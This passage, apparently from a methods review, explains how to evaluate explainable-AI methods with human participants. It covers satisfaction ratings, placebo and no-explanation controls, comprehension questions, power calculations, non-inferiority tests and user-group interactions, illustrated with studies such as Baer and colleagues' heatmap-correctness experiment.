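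To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. The bad explanations were also easy to spot, since they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements; a fluent explanation that is wrong would be a harder test.

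People's answers to the statements were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum), but this may only mean that the answers all reflect the same general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations that people rated highly on one quality, such as completeness, tended to get high ratings on others, such as trust.

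*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which contains a later version of the scale, warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used five of the statements but treated the results as exploratory, on the grounds that nobody had properly validated the scale.

### Empty explanations and Social Security

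An explanation can satisfy people without informing them. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", and they make a good non-informative control. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used them in *Beyond Satisfaction* to test whether people rate empty explanations differently from useful ones.

The 189 online participants had to choose the best age for people to start claiming US Social Security retirement benefits. Claiming later raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years in which to collect it. In ten practice scenarios, participants chose an age for each person and then saw the best age according to an online calculator. One group of 63 got no explanation. A second group read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group read a useful one, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should claim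 later to get larger payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Average error, in years | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had read empty ones. Their errors were also smaller than those of people given no explanation, but not quite significantly so (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Because the calculator supplied both the AI's answer and the correct one, the test cannot show whether people learned how the AI works or just learned about Social Security.

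Afterwards, participants rated several statements on a seven-point scale. Three of these, including "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations", measured satisfaction with the AI. Averaging the three, Shymanski and colleagues could rule out a difference of half a point or more between the groups given empty and useful explanations (p = 0.048). Satisfaction ratings alone would therefore not have shown which explanations helped.

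The result does not extend to three other statements, which asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios and solve new ones. For these, the data showed neither a significant difference between the groups nor equivalence. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on these statements (a correlation of −0.32 with error), whereas satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error. Specific questions about usefulness may therefore be more informative than questions about enjoyment. But participants had seen their errors and bonuses during the test, so they may have credited the explanations for a good score.

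### Text that changes ratings

Fluent text can also change what people think of an answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). "Plausible" here describes the answer, not the explanation. With each answer, they read an argument by GPT-4o for it, an argument against it, or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. These are the averages over the two sets of questions:

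| What people read | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Or the new raters may have used the middle of the scale more than those in the earlier study. That could not explain why wrong answers scored almost a point higher with an argument in favour than with one against, since Palta and colleagues collected ratings for both kinds of argument in the same way. The arguments changed people's opinions even though they contained no new evidence about the situation.

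Researchers therefore need to be careful when added text raises ratings of understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps explaining AI predictions, both alone and with an interpretation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven displays, and the results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention and honesty check.

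The experiment had no objective measure of understanding, so it cannot show that anyone understood the models better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it. The experiment also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, which would require cases where the AI was wrong. It did not include a comparison text with no information about the model, so a few fluent paragraphs without that information might have raised the ratings just as much.

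Ratings can rise for reasons other than better understanding. One of the texts, shown with a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works, yet perceived understanding rose more for this display than for any other.

### Comprehension questions

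Factual questions are better than ratings because they have right answers. Researchers know what each type of explanation shows, so they can write and score the questions without evidence annotations or knowledge of the model's actual reason. But if every question can be answered from the explanation, the test won't detect people who infer more than the explanation shows.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, included questions that the explanation could not answer and offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Their 316 participants saw how an AI scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some saw feature attributions, while others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

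Suppose a feature attribution shows that an applicant's number of loans lowered the score. People can correctly answer that this feature counted against the applicant, but they cannot tell whether another loan would lower the score further, because the attribution describes only the current number. In preliminary interviews, four of nine people still used attributions to infer what would happen if a feature changed. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most, although the curves do not show this either.

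In the main experiment, some participants saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. Others could also question a chatbot. One version of the chatbot pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question. The full version, called Explanation Navigator, also supplied another explanation that could. All participants answered ten questions about new applicants without using the chatbot. Only four of the questions were answerable.

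| Support during practice | Attributions, answerable | Attributions, unanswerable | Curves, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Judged by the answerable questions alone, most people seemed to understand the attributions reasonably well even without a chatbot. On the unanswerable questions, the same people usually drew conclusions the attributions did not support. Ratings would not have revealed this problem, because people in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand.

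Some of the low scores may reflect test-taking habits, since people expect questions to have answers and may be reluctant to choose "cannot tell". The chatbots may also have taught people to choose it more often. However, people who had used them also did better on the answerable questions, so they were not just choosing "cannot tell" regardless of the question. Researchers should still report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because anyone who chose "cannot tell" every time would score 60% overall without reading the explanation.

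An explanation that is easy to read may be especially easy to over-interpret. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared four types of explanation in an experiment with 200 people. Participants understood the explicit content of feature importance scores and decision boundary plots best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits.

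Even a perfect score on comprehension questions shows only that someone understands the explanation, which may itself be unfaithful.

### Asking people to state the rule

People's own accounts come closer to showing what they believe about the AI. For example, students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study mentioned the snow or background as something the wolf classifier might be using. Open questions can also reveal misunderstandings that the researchers would not have thought to ask about.

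Scoring these accounts is harder. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends breaking each account into concepts, relations and propositions, then calculating the share of the expert's that also appear in the participant's. An expert's three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control, for example, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. One of the propositions is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. This scoring takes time, and unless researchers also check the relations, a long account can score well by mentioning the right parts but connecting them wrongly.

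The method also needs an expert who knows how the system works, which most AI models don't have. Researchers could instead apply each participant's stated rule to new inputs and count how often the result matches the model's output. The rule "it says 'wolf' when there is snow" would do well on this check, while "it looks at the fur" would do badly or be too vague to apply.

Stating a rule and using it are different skills. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. It therefore recommends using more than one method. It also suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for collecting people's accounts.

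### Why feeling and ability come apart

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people given AI explanations felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. According to Shymanski and colleagues, people in that study rated their understanding lower after taking the test.

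The experiments in this section suggest how the illusion arises. When people rate their understanding, they can easily tell whether a text reads smoothly or a chart makes sense, but not whether they could predict the next output. They fill gaps in the explanation with assumptions, and the result feels as complete as if the explanation had supplied them. Nothing corrects these assumptions until people face a question they can get wrong. A rating given before a test therefore reflects how clear the explanation seemed, while one given afterwards may also reflect how well people think they did.

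### What ratings are good for

Low ratings are often more informative than high ones. If people say a display confuses them, designers have a reason to change it, whatever a later test shows. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, highlighted words in a job biography had the highest average rating for understanding, at 4.26. The lowest, at 3.32, went to a "beeswarm" plot, which uses the position and colour of many dots to show how each feature affects predictions across a whole dataset. Designers can use such ratings, which take little effort to collect, to decide which display to work on first.

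Specific questions can also help identify what is wrong with an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* had people rate complexity on a scale from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle. Explanations at either extreme were more often unsatisfying. In *Explanation Navigator*, people who had used the chatbot that only pointed out limits rated the attributions as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. They noticed that something was missing, even though their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly.

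Ratings are also a reasonable way to measure effort, because effort is partly how a task feels. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues that recorded response time, accuracy and satisfaction, and found that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. If two kinds of explanation lead to equally accurate predictions but people find one slow and tiring, the other is better for anyone who has to read dozens a day.

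## Comparison conditions, sample size and reading the results

Suppose people who see an explanation correctly predict 69% of an AI's outputs. To judge that result, researchers need comparison conditions that show how people would score without the explanation, or with a better or worse one. They also need enough participants, because part of the score may be luck.

Most researchers compare explanation methods without knowing how faithful each one is. In their 2026 experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues set the faithfulness of the explanations, which they call correctness, to exact levels.

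### Heatmaps between 55% and 100% correct

The 200 online participants saw jagged lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one Class A or Class B. Baer and colleagues generated each line as a random zigzag of 200 points and added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) 30 points long. The zigzag already had peaks and valleys of similar size, but only the added peak or valley determined the label.

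A heatmap on each line showed which stretch the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighting was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three, it was shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, with the same amount of noise.

The heatmap's position did not reveal the class, so the heatmap could stay on screen throughout. Participants had to look at the line under the highlighting and work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. They completed 20 training trials, in which they learned the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.50.

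| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

### What each comparison isolates

A group with no explanation shows what people can do using only the task, the examples and their own knowledge. The gap between this group and one with explanations is the explanation's total effect, which can include more than the effect of its content. An explanation may also make people study the input for longer, or trust a system more because it appears to justify itself. A non-informative control can have the same side effects without any information about the model, so comparing the explanation with the control isolates the content. With all three groups, researchers can split the total effect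 in two:

explanation − none = (explanation − control) + (control − none)

In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, useful explanations reduced the average test error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. This difference combines two effects. The content of the explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years, measured against empty explanations. The mere presence of text increased it by 0.18 years, measured by comparing empty explanations with none, though this increase could easily be chance (p = 0.47). With only one comparison group, the researchers would have reported either a clear success (against empty explanations, p = 0.0025) or a result just short of significance (against no explanation).

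Most of the studies reviewed in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* used a baseline with no explanation. The survey describes a proposal to use empty explanations instead, to offset people's tendency to respond well to any explanation. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 607 papers with user studies, lists missing baselines and missing placebo explanations among the field's common failings.

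Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, compared real explanations with no explanation and with uninformative ones. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases with a model's risk score, either alone or with a feature attribution. In one control condition the attribution listed random features, and in another it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Accuracy was 82.2% with the score alone, between 80.9% and 83.2% with three real attribution methods, 82.7% with random features and 81.2% with irrelevant ones. The real explanations did not measurably improve accuracy over the score alone or over the uninformative explanations.

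The analysts did feel more confident with real attributions than with fake ones, and they rated the available information much lower when the attribution was fake. Shymanski and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations of an unfamiliar subject. Experience may help people recognise an empty explanation, but three analysts are too few to establish this.

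#### Building a control

A good control looks like an explanation but neither informs nor misleads. The control maps used by Colin and colleagues nearly met this standard, since people who saw them predicted about as well as people who saw no explanation. As their control, Shymanski and colleagues wrote sentences that restated what participants already knew. They consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. A real explanation can outperform a misleading control without teaching people anything.

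Some convenient controls risk lowering people's scores. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case, although its readers were language models rather than people. Such an explanation is fluent and easy to obtain, but it may point to the wrong features for the case at hand. A no-explanation group would show whether this lowers scores.

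#### An explanation known to be correct

When people do badly with a real attribution method, its explanations may be unfaithful, or they may be faithful but hard to use. Giving another group explanations known to be correct helps separate these possibilities. If that group does well, inaccuracy is a likely cause of the first group's poor results. If it also does badly, a more faithful method is unlikely to solve the problem.

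In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people did better with fully correct heatmaps than with those that were 70% or 55% correct. But many did little better than guessing even with fully correct heatmaps, which showed them where to look but not what to look for.

Researchers can build this comparison only if they know what actually determined the model's decision, which usually requires artificial data or a planted flaw. Baer and colleagues chose abstract lines partly so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, as they could with photographs.

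### Order, learning and carry-over

People improve with practice, whether or not an explanation helps them. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) tested whether 244 people could predict a classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They first studied 20 reviews with the classifier's outputs, and later studied the same reviews again with explanations added. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations "by design". But by the second test, participants had also studied the examples twice and practised making predictions. A group that saw the same examples twice without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

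A fixed order causes similar trouble when people try several conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave their analysts the raw data first, then the risk scores, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with fake attributions that showed random features. Analysts took 67 seconds per purchase with TreeSHAP and 56 with the fake attributions. The researchers suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the end.

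Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the order. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) had participants teach an early and a late version of a model, and balanced which came first. This evens out the effects of practice and tiredness, but not necessarily those of knowledge that carries over. In Baer and colleagues' task, someone who learned from correct heatmaps that peaks and valleys matter could then use that rule with poor heatmaps, while someone who started with poor heatmaps would have much less to carry over. Baer and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one level of correctness.

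Using different people in each condition adds noise to the comparison, because some people are better at the task than others. When the same people try both conditions, much of that noise cancels out. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, testing 25 people in both can detect a difference that would otherwise require two groups of 50.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) had each person try only one of two systems in its first experiment, so that experience of one could not affect their evaluation of the other. In its second experiment, everyone tried both, which gave more statistical power. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also tests the same people with and without explanations, and uses a statistical model to adjust for repeated exposure and the difficulty of each case. Such a model can account for steady improvement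 over a session, but it is less able to correct for an insight that a person gains from one explanation and then applies to all later cases.

### Comprehension and attention checks

A comprehension check tests whether participants understand the instructions, while an attention check tests whether they are still concentrating later. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, participants had to identify which of three customer profiles they had just seen. Xuan and colleagues excluded people who failed two attention checks, which left 316 of the 320 recruited.

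Baer and colleagues assigned people to groups only after removing anyone who had failed the comprehension check twice, so the heatmaps could not influence who was removed. Excluding people after assignment is riskier. If poor explanations frustrate some people and they stop paying attention, removing them makes the poor explanations look better than they are.

Low scores on the main test are an especially bad reason for exclusion. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 28 scored below 0.80. Some may have been careless, and Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify effort online. But others may have tried hard and failed to find the rule, which is what the experiment was meant to detect. Strict screening also limits the conclusion to people who pass it. Baer and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating of 98% or more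 for past online work, so a less selective sample might have done worse.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can analyze the same experiment in dozens of ways, for example by comparing different pairs of groups, removing different participants or switching from accuracy to speed. If they try enough combinations, some results will look significant by chance. Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before they collect data. Collins writes in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that preregistration is increasingly common in psychology, and that public registers also give some idea of the studies that are never published.

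Choosing the main outcome in advance can matter as much as choosing the test, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards may be able to report the same study as a success or a failure. When Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts received the model's risk score, their accuracy rose significantly, from 76.6% to 82.2%. The share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not significant. The score mainly helped the analysts stop rejecting honest customers, but missed fraud costs the seller more.

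Baer and colleagues preregistered five comparisons between groups, with test accuracy as the outcome. They treated the ratings and stated rules as exploratory, so those findings need confirmation in a new experiment. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one false positive. But the three reductions in accuracy they detected had p-values of 0.006 or less, so all three would remain significant under the strictest common correction, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 for five comparisons.

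### How many people an experiment needs

The number of participants determines how small a difference an experiment can reliably detect. For two separate groups, the approximate formula is:

smallest detectable difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores in each group and *n* is the number of people. The value 1.645 is the threshold for a one-tailed test at the 5% level, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

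Researchers have to estimate the standard deviation before they have any data. Baer and colleagues assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.95. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, so here it is 0.60 / 3.46, or 0.173. With 50 people per group, the calculation is:

2.487 × √(0.173²/50 + 0.173²/50) = 2.487 × 0.0346 = 0.086

The experiment could therefore reliably detect a drop in accuracy of at least 8.6 percentage points. A two-tailed test, which also looks for an improvement, would have raised this minimum to 9.7 points.

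Baer and colleagues considered their estimate of the spread conservative, but scores in the two groups with the most accurate heatmaps varied more than they had assumed:

2.487 × √(0.237²/51 + 0.179²/51) = 2.487 × 0.0416 = 0.103

For these two groups, the smallest detectable difference was therefore about 10 points. The observed difference was 6.6 points and not quite significant (p = 0.059). The same difference would have given a p-value of about 0.03 if the spread had been as planned. With the actual spread, Baer and colleagues would have needed about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points.

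Adding test trials would have helped much less than adding people. On a 20-trial test, guessing alone produces a standard deviation of 0.11, so luck explains only a small part of the standard deviation of 0.237 among people shown fully correct heatmaps. Even an endless test would have reduced that figure only to about 0.22. The rest reflects differences between people who had learned to predict the AI and people who had not.

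Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment had 500 purchases per condition, so its averages are fairly precise for the three analysts who took part. With so few analysts, the averages are weak evidence of how others would respond.

#### Where sample sizes come from in practice

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022 and found that 88% did not justify their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88% reported no power analysis, the kind of calculation shown above. Papers that justified their sample sizes tended to have larger samples.

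In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), the reviewed studies averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. With the standard deviation that Baer and colleagues planned for, a study of 16 people in two groups would reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points.

A common shortcut is to plan for a conventional "medium" effect, as Xuan and colleagues did to arrive at 53 people per condition. For two groups, a medium effect is a difference of half a standard deviation, which is almost exactly Baer and colleagues' 8.6 points. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* warns that typical effects vary between fields, so a study planned around a conventional value may be too small. This is a serious concern for explanations because Haag's meta-analysis of decision tests found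 that explanations added an average of only 0.09 standard deviations to the benefit of AI advice. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small requires more than 1,500 people per group.

### When "no significant difference" is not evidence of equality

A non-significant result can mean that two explanations work about equally well, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to tell them apart. Mistaking the second case for proof of no difference is a persistent error across the sciences, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers cannot prove that a difference is exactly zero, but they can test whether it is too small to matter.

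To show that two conditions have similar results, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. An equivalence test then checks whether they can rule out differences beyond that margin in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. Shymanski and colleagues used the method to rule out a difference of half a year or more between the test errors of people given empty explanations and people given none (p = 0.036).

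A non-inferiority test checks only whether a new option is not much worse than the existing one. It suits cases where the new option has other advantages. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure that should work about as well as the standard one. A designer could use the same test to check whether a short explanation can replace a long one.

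Baer and colleagues set their margin at 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 trials. For each pair of groups, they ran an ordinary test for any reduction in accuracy and a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a reduction of 10 points or more. The two tests together have four possible verdicts:

| | Reduction of 10 points or more ruled out | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction detected | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
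| No reduction detected | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

For 85% against 100% correctness, the difference was −0.066 and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference, was 0.0416. The ordinary test divides the first figure by the second, which gives −1.58. This falls just short of the −1.66 needed for significance. The non-inferiority test adds the margin first, so (−0.066 + 0.10) / 0.0416 = 0.82, well short of the 1.66 needed to rule out a 10-point reduction. Both tests failed, so the comparison was inconclusive. These are the results for all five comparisons:

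| Comparison | Change in accuracy | p, any reduction | p, ruling out 10 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 points | 0.059 | 0.206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 points | 0.0001 | 0.886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 points | Below 0.0001 | 0.956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 points | 0.006 | 0.267 | Meaningful reduction |
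| 55% against 70% | −1.9 points | 0.232 | 0.001 | No meaningful difference |

Neither the first nor the last comparison would have been significant in an ordinary test, although the evidence is very different. For the first, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so heatmaps that are 85% correct might be nearly as useful as perfect ones or much worse. For the last, the interval is narrower, from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 3.2.

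The label "meaningful reduction" overstates the result, because it means only that accuracy fell and that a fall of 10 points or more remains possible. The estimated fall between 85% and 70% correctness was 8.1 points, less than the 10-point margin. Showing that a reduction exceeds 10 points requires another test, and only one of the five comparisons, 55% against 100%, would pass it (p = 0.044).

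The verdicts also depend on the margin. With a margin of 15 points, the comparison between 85% and 100% would have changed from "inconclusive" to "no meaningful difference". With a margin of 5 points, the comparison between 55% and 70% would have become inconclusive. Researchers therefore need to choose and justify the margin before they see the data. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace an earlier guideline devoted to this choice in medicine.

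Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that both explanations are understandable. People who saw heatmaps that were 70% correct had an average accuracy of 0.544, only 4.4 percentage points above chance. Accuracy with the worse heatmaps could not be 10 points lower unless they pushed people below chance, so the final finding of non-inferiority was almost guaranteed.

This also weakens Baer and colleagues' suggestion that further inaccuracy makes no difference below some threshold between 70% and 100% correctness. The estimated drops were 6.6, 8.1 and 1.9 points. A steady decline that stops when people reach guessing level would produce a similar pattern. An easier task, on which people scored well above chance even at 70% correctness, would distinguish the two explanations.

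### When the average describes almost nobody

Scores for fully correct heatmaps averaged 0.690 but formed two loose clusters, one high and one near chance. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored at least 0.80, whereas fewer than one would have been expected to score that high if everyone had been guessing. This split is the main result, and the mean alone doesn't show it. A group in which everyone understood the AI moderately well could have almost the same mean as one in which 45% of people averaged 0.90 and the rest 0.52. The actual split was less clean than in that example, since the median score was 0.70.

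Fewer people learned to predict the AI well when the heatmaps were less accurate, and nobody scored above 0.75 at 70% or 55% correctness. For a designer, the number of people who succeed matters more than the drop in the mean. If an explanation makes everyone slightly better at predicting the AI, improving its accuracy may be enough. If it works very well for some people and not at all for others, the second group may need instructions or a different format. Researchers should therefore plot individual scores, or at least report how many people passed a threshold set in advance.

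#### What participants thought the rule was

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two researchers coded each answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys. With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who stated the right rule scored at least 0.80. But only 12 of the 23 people who scored that high stated the right rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

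These 11 people may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlighting without being able to describe it. The coding was also imperfect, because a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, 17 people stated the right rule, but only 8 of them scored at least 0.80. Another 23 people, across all four groups, described only the heatmap, not the line. They may have struggled with the heatmap format itself, regardless of how accurate the heatmaps were.

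#### Why ratings barely tracked accuracy

Participants also rated five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was still 40% with heatmaps that were 70% correct and 37% with heatmaps that were 55% correct, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's outputs. Correlations between the ratings and test accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps and were mostly near zero in the other groups. Averaged over all four groups, the correlation was at most 0.24 for any statement.

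Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. A simpler reason applies to the two least accurate conditions, where most of the variation in scores was luck, which no rating could be expected to track. The standard deviations there, 0.131 and 0.125, are barely above the 0.11 that guessing would produce. This doesn't explain the group with 85% correctness, where some people scored well but most correlations were still near zero. However, with about 50 people per group, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 or more.

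### What a group without heatmaps would have added

Every participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment saw a heatmap, so the results show how much accuracy people lose when a heatmap is less correct, but not whether any of the heatmaps was better than none. Comparing the results with chance is a poor substitute for including a group without heatmaps, because that group might have beaten chance by learning from 20 rounds of feedback, even though Baer and colleagues designed the lines so that the important stretch would not be obvious.

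If a group without heatmaps had averaged 0.50, fully correct heatmaps would have raised accuracy by 19 points, and the 55% ones would have been roughly useless. If that group had averaged 0.60, correct heatmaps would have raised accuracy by only 9 points, and the 55% ones would have lowered it by 7.5 points by drawing attention to the wrong part of the line. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their poor heatmaps lacked usable information or distracted people.

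The 55% heatmaps were still informative, because more than half of the highlighting covered the right stretch, so they can't serve as a non-informative control either. A suitable control might have highlighted a random stretch of each line. If people did worse with random highlighting than with no heatmap, that would be direct evidence that the highlighting distracted them, and a designer would have reason to hide a heatmap of doubtful accuracy rather than show it with a warning.

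## Testing explanations with different user groups

All 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* lived in the UK or the US, had a university degree, and worked with invented lines that nobody had seen before. The finding that many people gain little even from a fully correct heatmap therefore applies to educated people who are new to the task. Engineers who read sensor traces every day might do much better. Extending an experiment's result to other kinds of people or other tasks requires another experiment, or a reason to think that the differences don't matter.

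### Choosing groups from the intended use

Suppose an AI scores loan applications. Developers would use explanations to find faults in the model, so researchers could plant a fault and count how many developers find it. Loan officers have to decide whether to follow a score, so researchers should test them on those decisions and include some wrong scores. Applicants want to know what would change the outcome, so researchers could ask them to name a change and then run the model to see whether it changes the outcome. Since almost anyone might apply for a loan, online volunteers could reasonably stand in for applicants, but not for developers or loan officers.

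"Expert" is too vague a label for choosing participants, because it can mean a radiologist who knows nothing about feature attributions or a data scientist who knows nothing about radiology. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that differences in users' knowledge explain many of the inconsistent results in the field. It recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis separately. Most studies only ask participants to rate their own knowledge, and these ratings may be inaccurate.

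A person's knowledge can also vary from one diagnosis to the next. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) surveyed 750 healthy lay people and found that explanations had little effect on trust when people already knew about the disease.

Groups may also judge explanations by different standards. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes research by Han and colleagues in which lay people's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, and domain experts' trust on how well it matched what they already knew. If so, experts might reject a correct explanation because the model relies on something strange, such as snow to identify wolves.

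### Why a pooled average can mislead

Imagine a prediction test with equal numbers of novices and experts:

| | No explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Experts | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 62.5% | 70% | 7.5 points |

The pooled gain of 7.5 points matches neither group's gain, and it depends on the mix of novices and experts the researchers recruited. It would be 12 points with four novices for every expert and 3 points with four experts for every novice.

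An interaction between explanation and group means that the explanation's effect differs between groups. Its size is one group's gain minus the other's:

interaction = (70 − 55) − (70 − 70) = 15 points

### How many people an interaction test needs

Interactions are expensive to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains why. Let *N* be the total number of people, divided equally between two user groups, with half of each group seeing the explanation. If scores in each of the four resulting cells have standard deviation *s*, the standard errors are:

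overall effect: 2*s* / √*N*

interaction: 4*s* / √*N*

The overall effect compares two averages, each based on half the participants. The interaction combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is twice as large.

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.17, close to what Baer and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment, the numbers needed to detect 10 points are:

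overall effect: *N* = (2.8 × 2 × 0.17 / 0.10)² ≈ 91

interaction: *N* = (2.8 × 4 × 0.17 / 0.10)² ≈ 363

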